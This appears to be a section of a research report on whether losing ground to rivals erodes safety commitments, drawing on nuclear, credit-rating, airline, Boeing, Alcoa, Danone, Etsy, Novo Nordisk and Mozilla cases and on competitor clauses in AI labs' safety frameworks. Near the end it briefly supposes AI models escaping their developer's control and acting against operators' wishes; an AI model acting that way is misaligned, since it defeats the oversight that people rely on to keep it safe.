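Nuclear power is the best-known case in which greater competition did not seem to make safety worse. From the late 1990s, US utilities with regulated prices transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some critics feared the new owners would neglect safety to make a quick profit. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at those that stayed under price regulation, and found that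 safety improved after the transfers. An earlier version, in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), estimates 17 percent fewer unplanned power changes, 46 percent fewer fires and 35 percent fewer serious enforcement actions. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but they make even a moderate increase in them unlikely.

A reactor is cheap to run once built, so each day of shutdown loses its owner a lot of money. Under the old system, utilities may have been able to pass part of that loss on to their customers. In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) stressed that the financial incentive to keep a plant safe depends on a strict regulator that can close unsafe ones. The owner of a plant about to shut for good might also skip repairs, since it would have few future profits to protect.

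The improvement now looks doubtful. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for unplanned reactor shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Competition therefore seems to have made little difference to this measure of nuclear safety. This is still evidence against any general rule that competition erodes safety, although the reactors' owners had not lost a lead and could not legally choose their own minimum standards.

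### Firms that lost their place

S&P's experience is the closest thing to a direct test. In December 2010 it changed an input it used to grade certain bonds backed by commercial property loans, but its reports to investors still showed figures calculated the old way. After investors asked questions in July 2011, S&P discovered the inconsistency and withdrew its preliminary ratings from a deal that was about to close, and the deal collapsed. For more than a year after that, nobody hired S&P to rate that type of bond.

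Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, studied how S&P tried to win the business back. They compared S&P's ratings with those from Moody's and Fitch for the same bonds. Before the collapse, S&P was no more generous than the others. Afterwards its ratings were on average 0.1 to 0.3 notches higher than theirs (a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+). The gap was wider for large deals and for companies that issued many bonds, which were the most valuable business. S&P's relative standards did not change for other types of commercial property bond, where it had not lost its place. In the published version, *Reputations and credit ratings* (2020), they reported that S&P's business partly recovered as its standards eased.

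This is strong evidence that S&P's loss of business led it to relax its standards. The loss was sudden, S&P had not relaxed its standards elsewhere, and the comparison holds the quality of each bond constant. However, issuers get private feedback from agencies before choosing which to hire. If they were especially wary of S&P after the failed deal, they might have hired it only when it was unusually generous, which would exaggerate the change. S&P also lost its place through its own mistake and had a damaged reputation to repair, unlike an AI company whose rival releases a better model.

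Japan provides a second test, one that did not involve a scandal. In 2007 the US securities regulator officially recognised a local firm, Japan Credit Rating Agency, and the large global agencies then lost market share in Japan. Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019), in *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, found that the global agencies' ratings of Japanese companies became more generous relative to their ratings of companies elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region. Across 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016, the agencies also became stricter after their market share rose. The researchers reason that an agency with a large share has more future business to lose if investors stop trusting it. The stricter ratings were not necessarily more accurate, however, because default rates did not rise as grades fell.

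### Just behind, far behind and ahead

Theories disagree about whether firms take more risks when they fall behind. Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that managers judge results against an aspiration level, a target based on the firm's own past performance and that of comparable firms. When results fall short, managers search for a remedy. Later researchers developed this into the prediction that firms below their aspirations take more risks. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued in 1981 that a serious threat has the opposite effect. In their account, a threatened organisation considers less information, concentrates decisions at the top and falls back on familiar routines, a response they called threat rigidity.

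S&P's behaviour fits aspiration theory well. Its market share had fallen far below its usual level, and it changed its methods to recover. The studies of debt and cash flow fit less well, because a firm that cannot afford maintenance may cut it without wanting to take risks.

Other evidence suggests that the danger is greatest close to the target. Caskey and Ozel, in *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), compared injury rates at US companies that beat, met or missed stock market analysts' profit forecasts. Rates were higher at companies that met the forecast or only just beat it than at those that missed it or beat it comfortably. Ozel put the difference at 10 to 15 percent in *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (2017). Heavier workloads and unusual cuts to discretionary spending accompanied the extra injuries. Managers have a strong motive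 to avoid even a tiny miss. When eBay fell one cent short of the forecast for the last quarter of 2004, its share price dropped 22 percent (Caskey and Ozel, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

These results need the same caution as the winners' results in the race experiment. Some companies probably met the forecast because they cut corners, and might otherwise have missed it. Their higher injury rate may show only which companies gave in to the pressure, and doesn't prove that companies further below the forecast felt less of it.

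Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a similar pattern among 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent gap between an airline's results and its profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. Rose assumed that higher profits always push accidents in the same direction, so that analysis could not have detected this pattern.

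Madsen's result resembles the patent-race models, in which competitors try hardest when they are close to each other. It is also compatible with threat rigidity, if airlines in deep trouble stick to established safety procedures. Another possible explanation is that regulators inspect troubled airlines more often. Even if threat rigidity occurs, it may not protect AI safety. An organisation that falls back on its routines might keep its testing rules, or it might give more power to executives who are most used to launching products.

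Firms that are ahead can also behave badly. In a 2010 study of large US manufacturing companies, Yuri Mishina and co-authors found that firms were more likely to break the law when they performed unusually well compared with their own aspirations or investors' expectations. They suggested that success can make managers overconfident, and that high expectations make them afraid of slipping back. An AI company with a valuable lead could have both problems. Anyone who studied only overtaken companies could therefore blame the loss of a lead for lapses that are just as common among leaders.

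## What became of commitments at companies outside AI that lost ground?

The rating agency S&P eased its standards after it lost business, but the statistics don't show who inside the agency wanted the change or what else they considered. Histories of individual companies sometimes include these details. Boeing and Alcoa made decisions about physical safety under commercial strain. Danone, Etsy, Novo Nordisk and Mozilla had committed themselves to a purpose besides profit, through a legal status, a certificate, an unusual owner or a public promise.

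### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's safety commitments were partly law and partly its own engineering rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. Boeing also set internal requirements for each new system, including one that MCAS, a piece of flight software, "not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane".

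The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to use up to 15 percent less fuel. The next month, Boeing's head of commercial aircraft, James Albaugh, told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the competing 737. He preferred to design a new small plane for later in the decade.

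Pressure from American Airlines changed Boeing's mind. The airline had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, but in the spring of 2011 its chief executive warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. In July it ordered 260, half of them A320neos. It also agreed to buy 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing launched the plane in August with commitments for 496 from five airlines. One analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. In 2011 as a whole, Airbus took 1,419 net orders and Boeing took 805.

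Boeing then made two promises to customers that left little room to address safety problems. One was the schedule, which managers tracked with a countdown clock in a conference room. The programme's former head, Keith Leverkuhn, described the clock to investigators as an "excitement generator". In 2012 Boeing saved money by cutting 2,000 hours from the retesting of the plane's electronics. The other promise was that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without training in a flight simulator. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of every MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 planes on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million.

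MCAS made the simulator promise harder to keep. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. MCAS countered this by pushing the nose down automatically. In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidance, and judged the result "catastrophic". Seven months later, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training.

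In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis for the new version. MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time, although an employee had asked in 2015 whether that made it vulnerable.

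Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The House committee concluded that MCAS as delivered violated Boeing's own design requirements, so in this report's terms Boeing breached a commitment it had never withdrawn.

Boeing did not fully accept this account. It said the plane had met FAA rules, and the committee conceded that many of the failures broke no regulation. In its reply to the report, Boeing (2020) said it had cooperated fully and adopted many recommendations from earlier reviews. It also acknowledged "hard lessons" and pointed to more than 375,000 hours of engineering and testing and 1,300 test flights on the revised plane, according to Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for 'Horrific Culmination' of Failures* (2020). Republicans on the committee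 called the report partisan (Levin, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, 2020). But in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

There is very good evidence that Airbus's success caused the launch decision, because Boeing had rejected the same plan only months before. The evidence that Airbus's success caused the later safety failures is weaker. Boeing delivered more airliners than Airbus every year from 2012 to 2018, when it made most of the decisions about MCAS. It also had enough money to spend $43.1 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019. Current and former employees told the committee that finance had begun to outrank engineering after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, long before the A320neo.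 The most likely explanation is that the rush of 2011 produced contracts and a design that Boeing kept after it had recovered, and that the company's habits were already changing.

### Alcoa and the goal of zero injuries

Paul O'Neill became chief executive of the US aluminium producer Alcoa in 1987 and announced that nobody should be hurt at work there. The company was already in roughly the best fifth for avoiding injuries, he recalled in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Paul H. O'Neill, MPA* (2017). He gave employees his home telephone number so that they could report managers who failed to fix hazards. Each of 26 vice presidents had to call him whenever an injury in their unit made someone miss a day's work. O'Neill called safety a "precondition" and wanted hazards fixed the same day, without waiting for next year's budget, according to ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001).

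Alcoa's first commercial test came when the price of aluminium fell by more than half between 1988 and 1993, partly because former Soviet producers were selling their surplus abroad. Alcoa made almost no profit in 1993 but was still the world's largest producer. It lost that position in 2007, when a merger made the Russian company Rusal larger.

Nobody outside Alcoa seems to have forced O'Neill to choose between safety and profit. Some investors were sceptical at first, and Charles Duhigg, in *The Power of Habit* (2012), describes one who told clients to sell their Alcoa shares after hearing O'Neill's opening speech about safety. Managers resisted his focus on safety more persistently, and O'Neill remembered them objecting that the company could not afford it.

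Alcoa's injury rate fell from 1.86 lost-workday cases per 100 workers in 1987 to 0.14 in February 2001, according to ISHN. Alcoa later reported a rate of 0.121, compared with 1.8 for US industry in 2001. It described this as an 85 percent improvement since 1992, which implies a rate of about 0.8 in that year. So the rate had fallen by more than half by the time the price slump was well under way, and it kept falling during the slump.

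The improvement also outlasted O'Neill, who stepped down as chief executive in 1999. Alcoa first reported an injury rate below 0.1 in its report for 2004. The rate appears to have risen slightly after the company lost its lead in output. It then fell by 31 percent to 0.09 in 2013, according to EHS Today's *Alcoa Reports ‘Safest, Most Environmentally Efficient Year on Record’*. Alcoa (2016) reported a 21 percent increase in 2016, but when rates are this low, a few extra injuries can change them by a large percentage. Alcoa strengthened its commitment under O'Neill and then broadly kept it.

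These are mostly the company's own figures, and a lost-workday rate can make an employer look safer than it is. O'Neill complained that hospitals hid injuries by moving hurt staff to desk jobs, and a factory could do the same. Alcoa's rate for all recordable injuries, which is harder to lower in this way, also improved for eighteen consecutive years to 2004. Three people still died in 2004, the year of the record low.

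O'Neill often mentioned that Alcoa's market value rose from $4 billion to $36 billion during his time there. Much of that increase came from acquisitions and a rising stock market. But if fixing hazards also made the factories run better, as he believed, Alcoa never faced the choice between safety and speed in the racing models.

### Danone's legal mission

In June 2020 shareholders of the French food company Danone voted to make it an *entreprise à mission*, with more than 99 percent of votes cast in favour. This status, which France created in 2019, requires a company to write a purpose and social goals into its articles of association. A committee monitors the company's progress and an independent body checks it. Danone's chairman and chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, told shareholders they had toppled the statue of the free-market economist Milton Friedman.

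Danone was already trailing its rivals on the stock market. Its shares had gained 11 percent since October 2014, while Nestlé's had gained 43 percent and Unilever's 55 percent, according to The Daily Upside. The pandemic widened the gap in sales. Danone sells a lot of bottled water to restaurants, which had closed. Its comparable sales fell 1.5 percent in 2020, while Nestlé's grew 3.6 percent.

Bluebell Capital Partners, an activist fund, began pressing Danone for change in January 2021. Artisan Partners, Danone's third-largest shareholder with about 3 percent, joined it. The Conversation reported that the two together owned less than 6 percent. They wanted Danone to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive, and they wanted Faber to leave. At the start of March the board announced that he would step down as chief executive but remain chairman. The funds kept up their campaign, and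 on 15 March Just Food reported that he had left altogether.

FoodNavigator's *Danone jettisons Faber as Chairman and CEO* (2021) doubted that sustainability would remain a strategic priority, but the investment firm Mirabaud expected it to endure because Danone's leaders had talked of a dual economic and social mission since the 1970s. The legal status survived, and Danone's annual filings have continued to report on the mission. By the definitions used here, the company kept its commitment.

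There are two plausible explanations for why the status outlasted Faber. One is that it was hard to remove, since changing a French company's articles takes two-thirds of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting, whereas the board could replace Faber without one. The other is that hardly anyone wanted to remove it. According to IMD, Bluebell objected to the balance Faber had struck between shareholders and sustainability, not to the sustainability agenda itself. The law does not prescribe how much profit a company must give up for its mission. If the company neglects its goals, a court can take away its right to use the label, which is a mild penalty. Faber's successors could therefore change the strategy considerably while keeping the status.

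### Etsy's B Corp certificate

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, became a certified B Corp in 2012. The certificate comes from B Lab, a non-profit that scores companies on their treatment of workers, communities and the environment. When Etsy listed its shares in April 2015, it was one of the first certified companies to do so, and its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, linked the company's success to its social mission.

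B Lab required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation to keep its certification, which would otherwise lapse in 2017, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Etsy's IPO* (2015). Etsy had warned investors that losing the certification could harm its reputation.

Etsy was still the best-known marketplace of its kind in 2017, although Amazon had opened a competing one in 2015. But Etsy had lost its profits and the confidence of investors. It lost $421,000 in the first quarter of 2017, after a profit of $1.2 million a year earlier, and its shares fell 14 percent on the news, according to Fortune's *E-commerce Site Etsy Names New CEO as Shares Plummet 14%* (2017).

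A small investor, Black-and-White Capital, called on Etsy to consider selling itself. Its head, Seth Wunder, criticised overheads of nearly a quarter of revenue (Technical.ly, 2017). Two larger investors, TPG and Dragoneer, then disclosed stakes of 4.3 and 3.7 percent and also urged the company to look at its options. Etsy replaced Dickerson with Josh Silverman, a member of its board. It cut 230 jobs during the year, or 22 percent of its staff (Market Realist, *Etsy in 2017*, 2018).

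Late in 2017 Silverman announced that Etsy would give up its B Corp certificate. He called conversion a complicated and untested process for a company that was already public, according to EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure*. Etsy published its own social and environmental goals instead.

Etsy would have faced the 2017 deadline even if it had been thriving, so the investors' campaign may not explain why it didn't convert. Silverman's reason also had some substance. Delaware, where Etsy is incorporated, required the approval of two-thirds of the shares for a conversion, and in some cases shareholders who objected could demand that the company buy them out. Delaware relaxed these rules in 2020, and in early 2021 the software company Veeva became the first listed company to convert. If Etsy had been doing better and Dickerson had stayed, it might have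 tried to convert in 2017, or he might have made the same decision as Silverman. Etsy's share price roughly doubled between Dickerson's removal and the end of the year, showing no sign of the feared damage to its reputation.

### Novo Nordisk and its foundation

Novo Nordisk's main commitment is its ownership structure. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls 77 percent of the votes, Asianet Newsable reported, though it owns just over a quarter of the shares. The foundation's charter requires it to give the company a stable base and to support scientific and humanitarian causes. Novo Nordisk's articles of association commit the company to operating in a financially, environmentally and socially responsible way.

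Novo Nordisk led the market for modern weight-loss drugs after launching Wegovy in 2021. Then Eli Lilly introduced a stronger one. In a direct comparison that Lilly published in May 2025, patients lost an average of 20.2 percent of their weight on Lilly's drug and 13.7 percent on Wegovy. By mid-2025 Lilly had about 57 percent of the US market for this class of medicine. In July Novo Nordisk cut its forecast for annual sales growth from 13–21 percent to 8–14 percent, and its shares fell by more than a fifth in a day.

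The foundation pushed for change at Novo Nordisk. The company had already replaced its chief executive when the foundation and the board disagreed over how much to change the board's membership. According to the statement in Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), the board wanted to add a few people with new skills and otherwise preserve continuity, while the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". The board recognised that the foundation had enough votes to get its way and called a shareholders' meeting.

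Seven of the twelve directors, including the chairman, Helge Lund, left at that meeting on 14 November 2025 (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Four of the five who stayed (listed by Deccan Herald) represented employees, and the fifth, Kasim Kutay, ran the foundation's investment company. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016, replaced Lund and intended to stay for at most three years.

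The foundation's control therefore survived, and the outcome counts as kept. But the case gives reason to doubt that a foundation will protect a company from commercial haste. Despite its stated public purpose, the foundation insisted on a faster change than the directors who lost their seats had argued for. This isn't a failure of the structure, since looking after the company's business is part of the foundation's charter, and nothing suggests that it wanted to weaken drug safety. Foundation ownership did ensure that the response to Lilly came from a long-term owner rather than a hedge fund, but it didn't make that response gentler.

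### Mozilla's promise about data

A non-profit foundation owns Mozilla, the company that makes the Firefox web browser, so Mozilla has no shareholders to demand a higher profit. Firefox competed on privacy, and an FAQ on Mozilla's website said of selling users' personal data, "Never have, never will." Forrester recorded that the answer ended with "That's a promise."

Firefox's share of the world's browser use peaked at just under a third around the end of 2009, according to the web-traffic firm StatCounter. Google's Chrome, launched in 2008, overtook it in late 2011, and by early 2025 Firefox's share was less than 3 percent. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, got most of its income from Google, which paid to be the browser's default search engine. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in May 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90 percent of the company's revenue and that about 85 percent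 of that came from Google. A US court had ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, which put the payments at risk.

On 26 February 2025, Mozilla announced new terms of use for Firefox. Users soon noticed that its promise not to sell their personal data had disappeared from the Firefox FAQ page. Two days after the announcement, Mozilla explained in *An update on our terms of use* (2025) that some laws define a "sale" of data very broadly. California's definition covers making personal information available to another business in exchange for anything of value. Mozilla maintained that it doesn't sell data in the usual sense, but wrote that it shares some with partners to keep Firefox "commercially viable", mostly through advertising, after removing identifying details or combining many users' records. It revised the terms in response to complaints but did not restore the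 promise.

Mozilla's change is closest to a weakening without notice, which the company defended openly once people objected. Its legal explanation is partly reasonable, since flatly denying that it sells data is risky if a court might call an advertising deal a sale. But California's law had applied since January 2020, and Mozilla left the promise up for five more years. If the law's broad definition of a sale covers what Mozilla was doing, Mozilla was already breaking the literal promise before removing it. Firefox's decline left Mozilla looking for income from advertising, which made the old promise hard to defend, but nobody has shown that the decline caused the rewording.

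### What separates the commitments that survived?

| Company | Commitment | Ground lost | Legal force | Who controls the votes | Cost of keeping it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Safety requirements for the 737 MAX | Orders, to Airbus | Strong for federal rules, weak for internal ones | Many shareholders | High: delay and simulator training | Breached |
| Alcoa | No injuries at work | Profit in the early 1990s; output lead in 2007 | Weak: a management policy that went beyond the law | Many shareholders | Low, in O'Neill's view | Strengthened, then kept |
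| Danone | Mission in its articles | Sales growth and share price | Strong: two-thirds vote to remove | Many shareholders | Low | Kept |
| Etsy | B Corp certificate | Profit and investors' confidence | Weak: a voluntary certificate | Many shareholders | Fairly high: changing its legal form | Lapsed |
| Novo Nordisk | Control by a foundation | US market for weight-loss drugs, to Eli Lilly | Strong | A foundation | Low for the foundation | Kept |
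| Mozilla | Never to sell users' data | Browser users, to Chrome | Fairly weak: a statement on a website | A non-profit | High: legal risk or lost advertising | Weakened without notice |

Of the factors compared, ownership was the worst predictor of whether a commitment survived. Novo Nordisk and Mozilla both have an owner with a public purpose, but only one of their commitments survived. Among the four companies with ordinary shareholders, two commitments survived.

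Legal form is a somewhat better predictor of which commitments lasted. Danone and Novo Nordisk had written theirs into documents that are hard to change, and both lasted. Etsy's certificate and Mozilla's web page were much easier to abandon. Alcoa is an exception, because O'Neill's goal lasted without legal force. Boeing is harder to classify, because it was subject to some of the most detailed safety law in any industry, but the requirement it most clearly broke was one it had set itself. Legal form also protected only what the documents contained. Danone and Novo Nordisk kept their structures but replaced the people who ran them, so the same words could lead to quite different decisions.

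In the six cases, companies kept the three commitments that were cheap to keep and abandoned or broke the three that were expensive. This agrees with the argument from the racing models that companies are more likely to break a promise once keeping it requires a sacrifice.

The perfect fit depends on judging costs with hindsight. In 1987 most managers would have thought that eliminating injuries from aluminium smelters was extremely expensive, and O'Neill's own staff told him so. If Alcoa's commitment counts as costly, the pattern has an exception. Boeing presents the opposite problem, because simulator training looks inexpensive in hindsight. The discount it had promised Southwest was about 7 or 8 percent of the $12–15 million that the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated it earned on each MAX, whereas the crashes had cost it nearly $19 billion by January 2020. Cost can explain these decisions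 only if it means the cost that managers expected at the time, and the records don't show that equally well for every company.

With only six cases, a trait could also match the outcomes by chance. Suppose three of the six companies kept their commitments, and an irrelevant trait is randomly assigned to three of the six. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so the trait has a 1 in 20 chance of matching exactly the three that kept their commitments. With three independent traits of this kind, the chance that at least one matches is about 14 percent. Deciding what counts as "cheap" or "strong" after seeing the outcomes makes a false match even more likely.

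These companies are also not a representative sample. Boeing is famous because its planes crashed, and Alcoa because its injury rate fell so far. A company that lost ground and kept an ordinary safety policy would attract no investigation and few articles. A better test would follow every publicly traded company that held a B Corp certificate in a given year, or some other complete group, whether or not anything dramatic happened.

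Hand-picked cases are more useful for disproving general rules than for estimating how often something happens. Alcoa's case refutes the claim that commercial strain always erodes safety. Mozilla's shows that a non-profit owner can't guarantee a promise to users, and Boeing's shows that a regulator's approval doesn't guarantee that a company has followed its own safety rules. The cases reveal much less about whether a structure such as Danone's or Novo Nordisk's would last if keeping it meant giving up a lot, because neither company had to do so.

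## What do AI companies' safety policies say should happen when a rival is ahead?

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all contain competitor clauses, passages that make the company's duties depend on what rivals do. Boeing and Mozilla had no written rule about what a rival's success would permit them to do. Most competitor clauses depend on whether a rival is being careless with a dangerous model, and only Anthropic's also depend on who is ahead.

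### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) has the clearest clause, in section 4.3. OpenAI could lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

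OpenAI's safety policy has a clause that lets it change how strong its safeguards must be, but not waive them, if a rival releases a high-risk model without good safeguards. Fortune (2025) described this slightly loosely, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI doesn't have to be behind for the clause to apply, because a rival with a worse model overall could trigger it through poor safeguards in biology alone, and a rival with a better model and good safeguards would not trigger it.

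Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development, responded to the new framework by saying that the race to the bottom was speeding up. OpenAI had anticipated this criticism and said it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid such a race. But a company can meet that condition with weak safeguards if its rival's are weaker. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, an invented company, Alder, could drop from 80 to 31 and still be more protective than a rival scoring 30. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and Alder itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

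Rivals also affect OpenAI's routine decisions. Under section 4.2, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. None of the four conditions applies to that assessment. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore help OpenAI's safeguards be judged sufficient without the acknowledgement that section 4.3 requires. OpenAI does, however, promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary.

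### Anthropic's footnote and its replacement

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2, in October 2024, had a much broader exception in a footnote, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then also invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

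Anthropic changed its default commitments in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy set demanding safeguards for future models but let Anthropic lower them if rivals were careless. The new one starts with less demanding safeguards, and Anthropic promises more only if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. Whatever rivals do, it still promises to maintain its existing protections, including filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons.

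Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) lists three scenarios in which competitors' positions or practices create duties for Anthropic. Two concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

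| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
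| General upleveling | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's duty to delay while in the lead ends once that lead is no longer significant. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and considers a lead of less than one month insignificant. If its rivals keep advancing while it waits, the duty expires after three months, even if Anthropic has made no progress in containing the risk. The policy doesn't define a significant lead, and recent leads in model capability have seldom lasted much more than three months, so the delay could be very short. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model takes precautions only as far as its lead allows.

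None of the appendix's scenarios requires Anthropic to delay if a careless competitor is level with it or ahead. Even one such competitor removes the duty to match the careful ones, because that duty applies only if all competitors in that position are careful. The appendix is therefore weakest when a less careful rival overtakes a safety-focused company, which is the situation people most often worry about. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

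OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses also have opposite effects when a company can't tell what its rivals are doing. Under section 4.3, OpenAI needs rigorous confirmation before it lowers its safeguards, so they stay in place while it is uncertain. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence, so it can continue when it is unsure. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

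### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, Google considers rivals in its ordinary decisions about releasing a model that could help someone carry out an attack, not under a separate competitor clause. It weighs how well its safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and how often people have attempted similar misuse. It also considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If similarly capable models have few protections, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

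Google applies similar reasoning to the theft of model weights. It can judge its security adequate if that security matches or exceeds that of similar models, whereas OpenAI's clause requires safeguards better than the careless rival's. Google doesn't promise to announce when such a comparison has affected a decision. For models that could do the work of any of its AI research teams, it recommends a level of security meant to resist theft by states, but says the whole field must adopt it.

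Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from April 2026 and was still the latest version on the company's list in late July. It strengthened the framework in one respect, by adding lower capability levels to spot less extreme risks sooner (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, updated April 2026).

Meta and xAI, whose policies also appear in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, took different approaches in 2025. Meta's February 2025 framework defined its most serious category by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read literally, this definition excludes a model if a rival's model offers the same dangerous help. xAI's August 2025 framework set numerical limits that don't depend on rivals, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in its tests.

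OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly avoid the problem in Meta's wording by comparing a model's dangerous abilities with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. Google's baseline for misuse is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best models of 2023. A rival's new release can't make a model count as less dangerous by these measures, though it can affect which safeguards the company considers necessary.

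### Testing the logic of marginal risk

Anthropic describes marginal risk analysis as the argument that its own systems pose relatively lower risks given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Whether this argument is right depends on how the companies' risks combine.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so the total risk is 41 percent. With four developers it would be 34.4 percent, so the fifth adds only 6.6 percentage points.

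Each of the five developers can make the same calculation by treating the other four as given. Their five shares of 6.6 points add up to about 33, so roughly 8 points of the total risk are not counted in any developer's share. Each developer's calculated share also shrinks as more developers raise the total risk. With twenty such developers, the total risk would be 88 percent, yet each could say that it added less than 1.4 points.

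One company's precautions seem to make little difference in this example, too. If one of the five halves its own risk, the total falls from 41 to 37.7 percent, whereas if all five do so, it falls to 22.6 percent. But at the original risk levels, each company adds 6.6 points to the total. That is an enormous risk to impose on everyone, and only about a third less than the 10 points a company would impose if it were the only developer. When risks are independent, having rivals is therefore a poor excuse for a company to impose that risk.

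A rival's conduct is a much better excuse when the risks overlap, because someone seeking help with a weapon needs only one model that provides it. Suppose Birch, Alder's invented rival, releases a model without safeguards that creates a 10 percent chance of an attack. If Alder's model offers exactly the same help, removing its safeguards adds no risk, because attackers can already use Birch's. But once Alder has removed them, Birch can make the same argument about Alder's model. Each company's marginal risk is then zero, even though together they created the entire 10 percent risk.

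Risks from a model escaping its developer's control probably overlap less than misuse risks do, since each careless developer creates another opportunity for something to go wrong. Google's framework is broadly consistent with this distinction. For models that greatly speed up AI research, Google is concerned about misuse and also about models acting against their operators' wishes. The framework lists rivals' models as a factor in judging misuse risks, but not in deciding whether to release these research-accelerating models. However, neither list of factors is exhaustive.

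Anthropic's word "unavoidably" may also be too strong, because the risk from a rival is not fixed if the rival would slow down when Anthropic does, as rivals do in Gan's model. A company that treats its rivals' behaviour as given would then underestimate how much its own restraint reduces risk.

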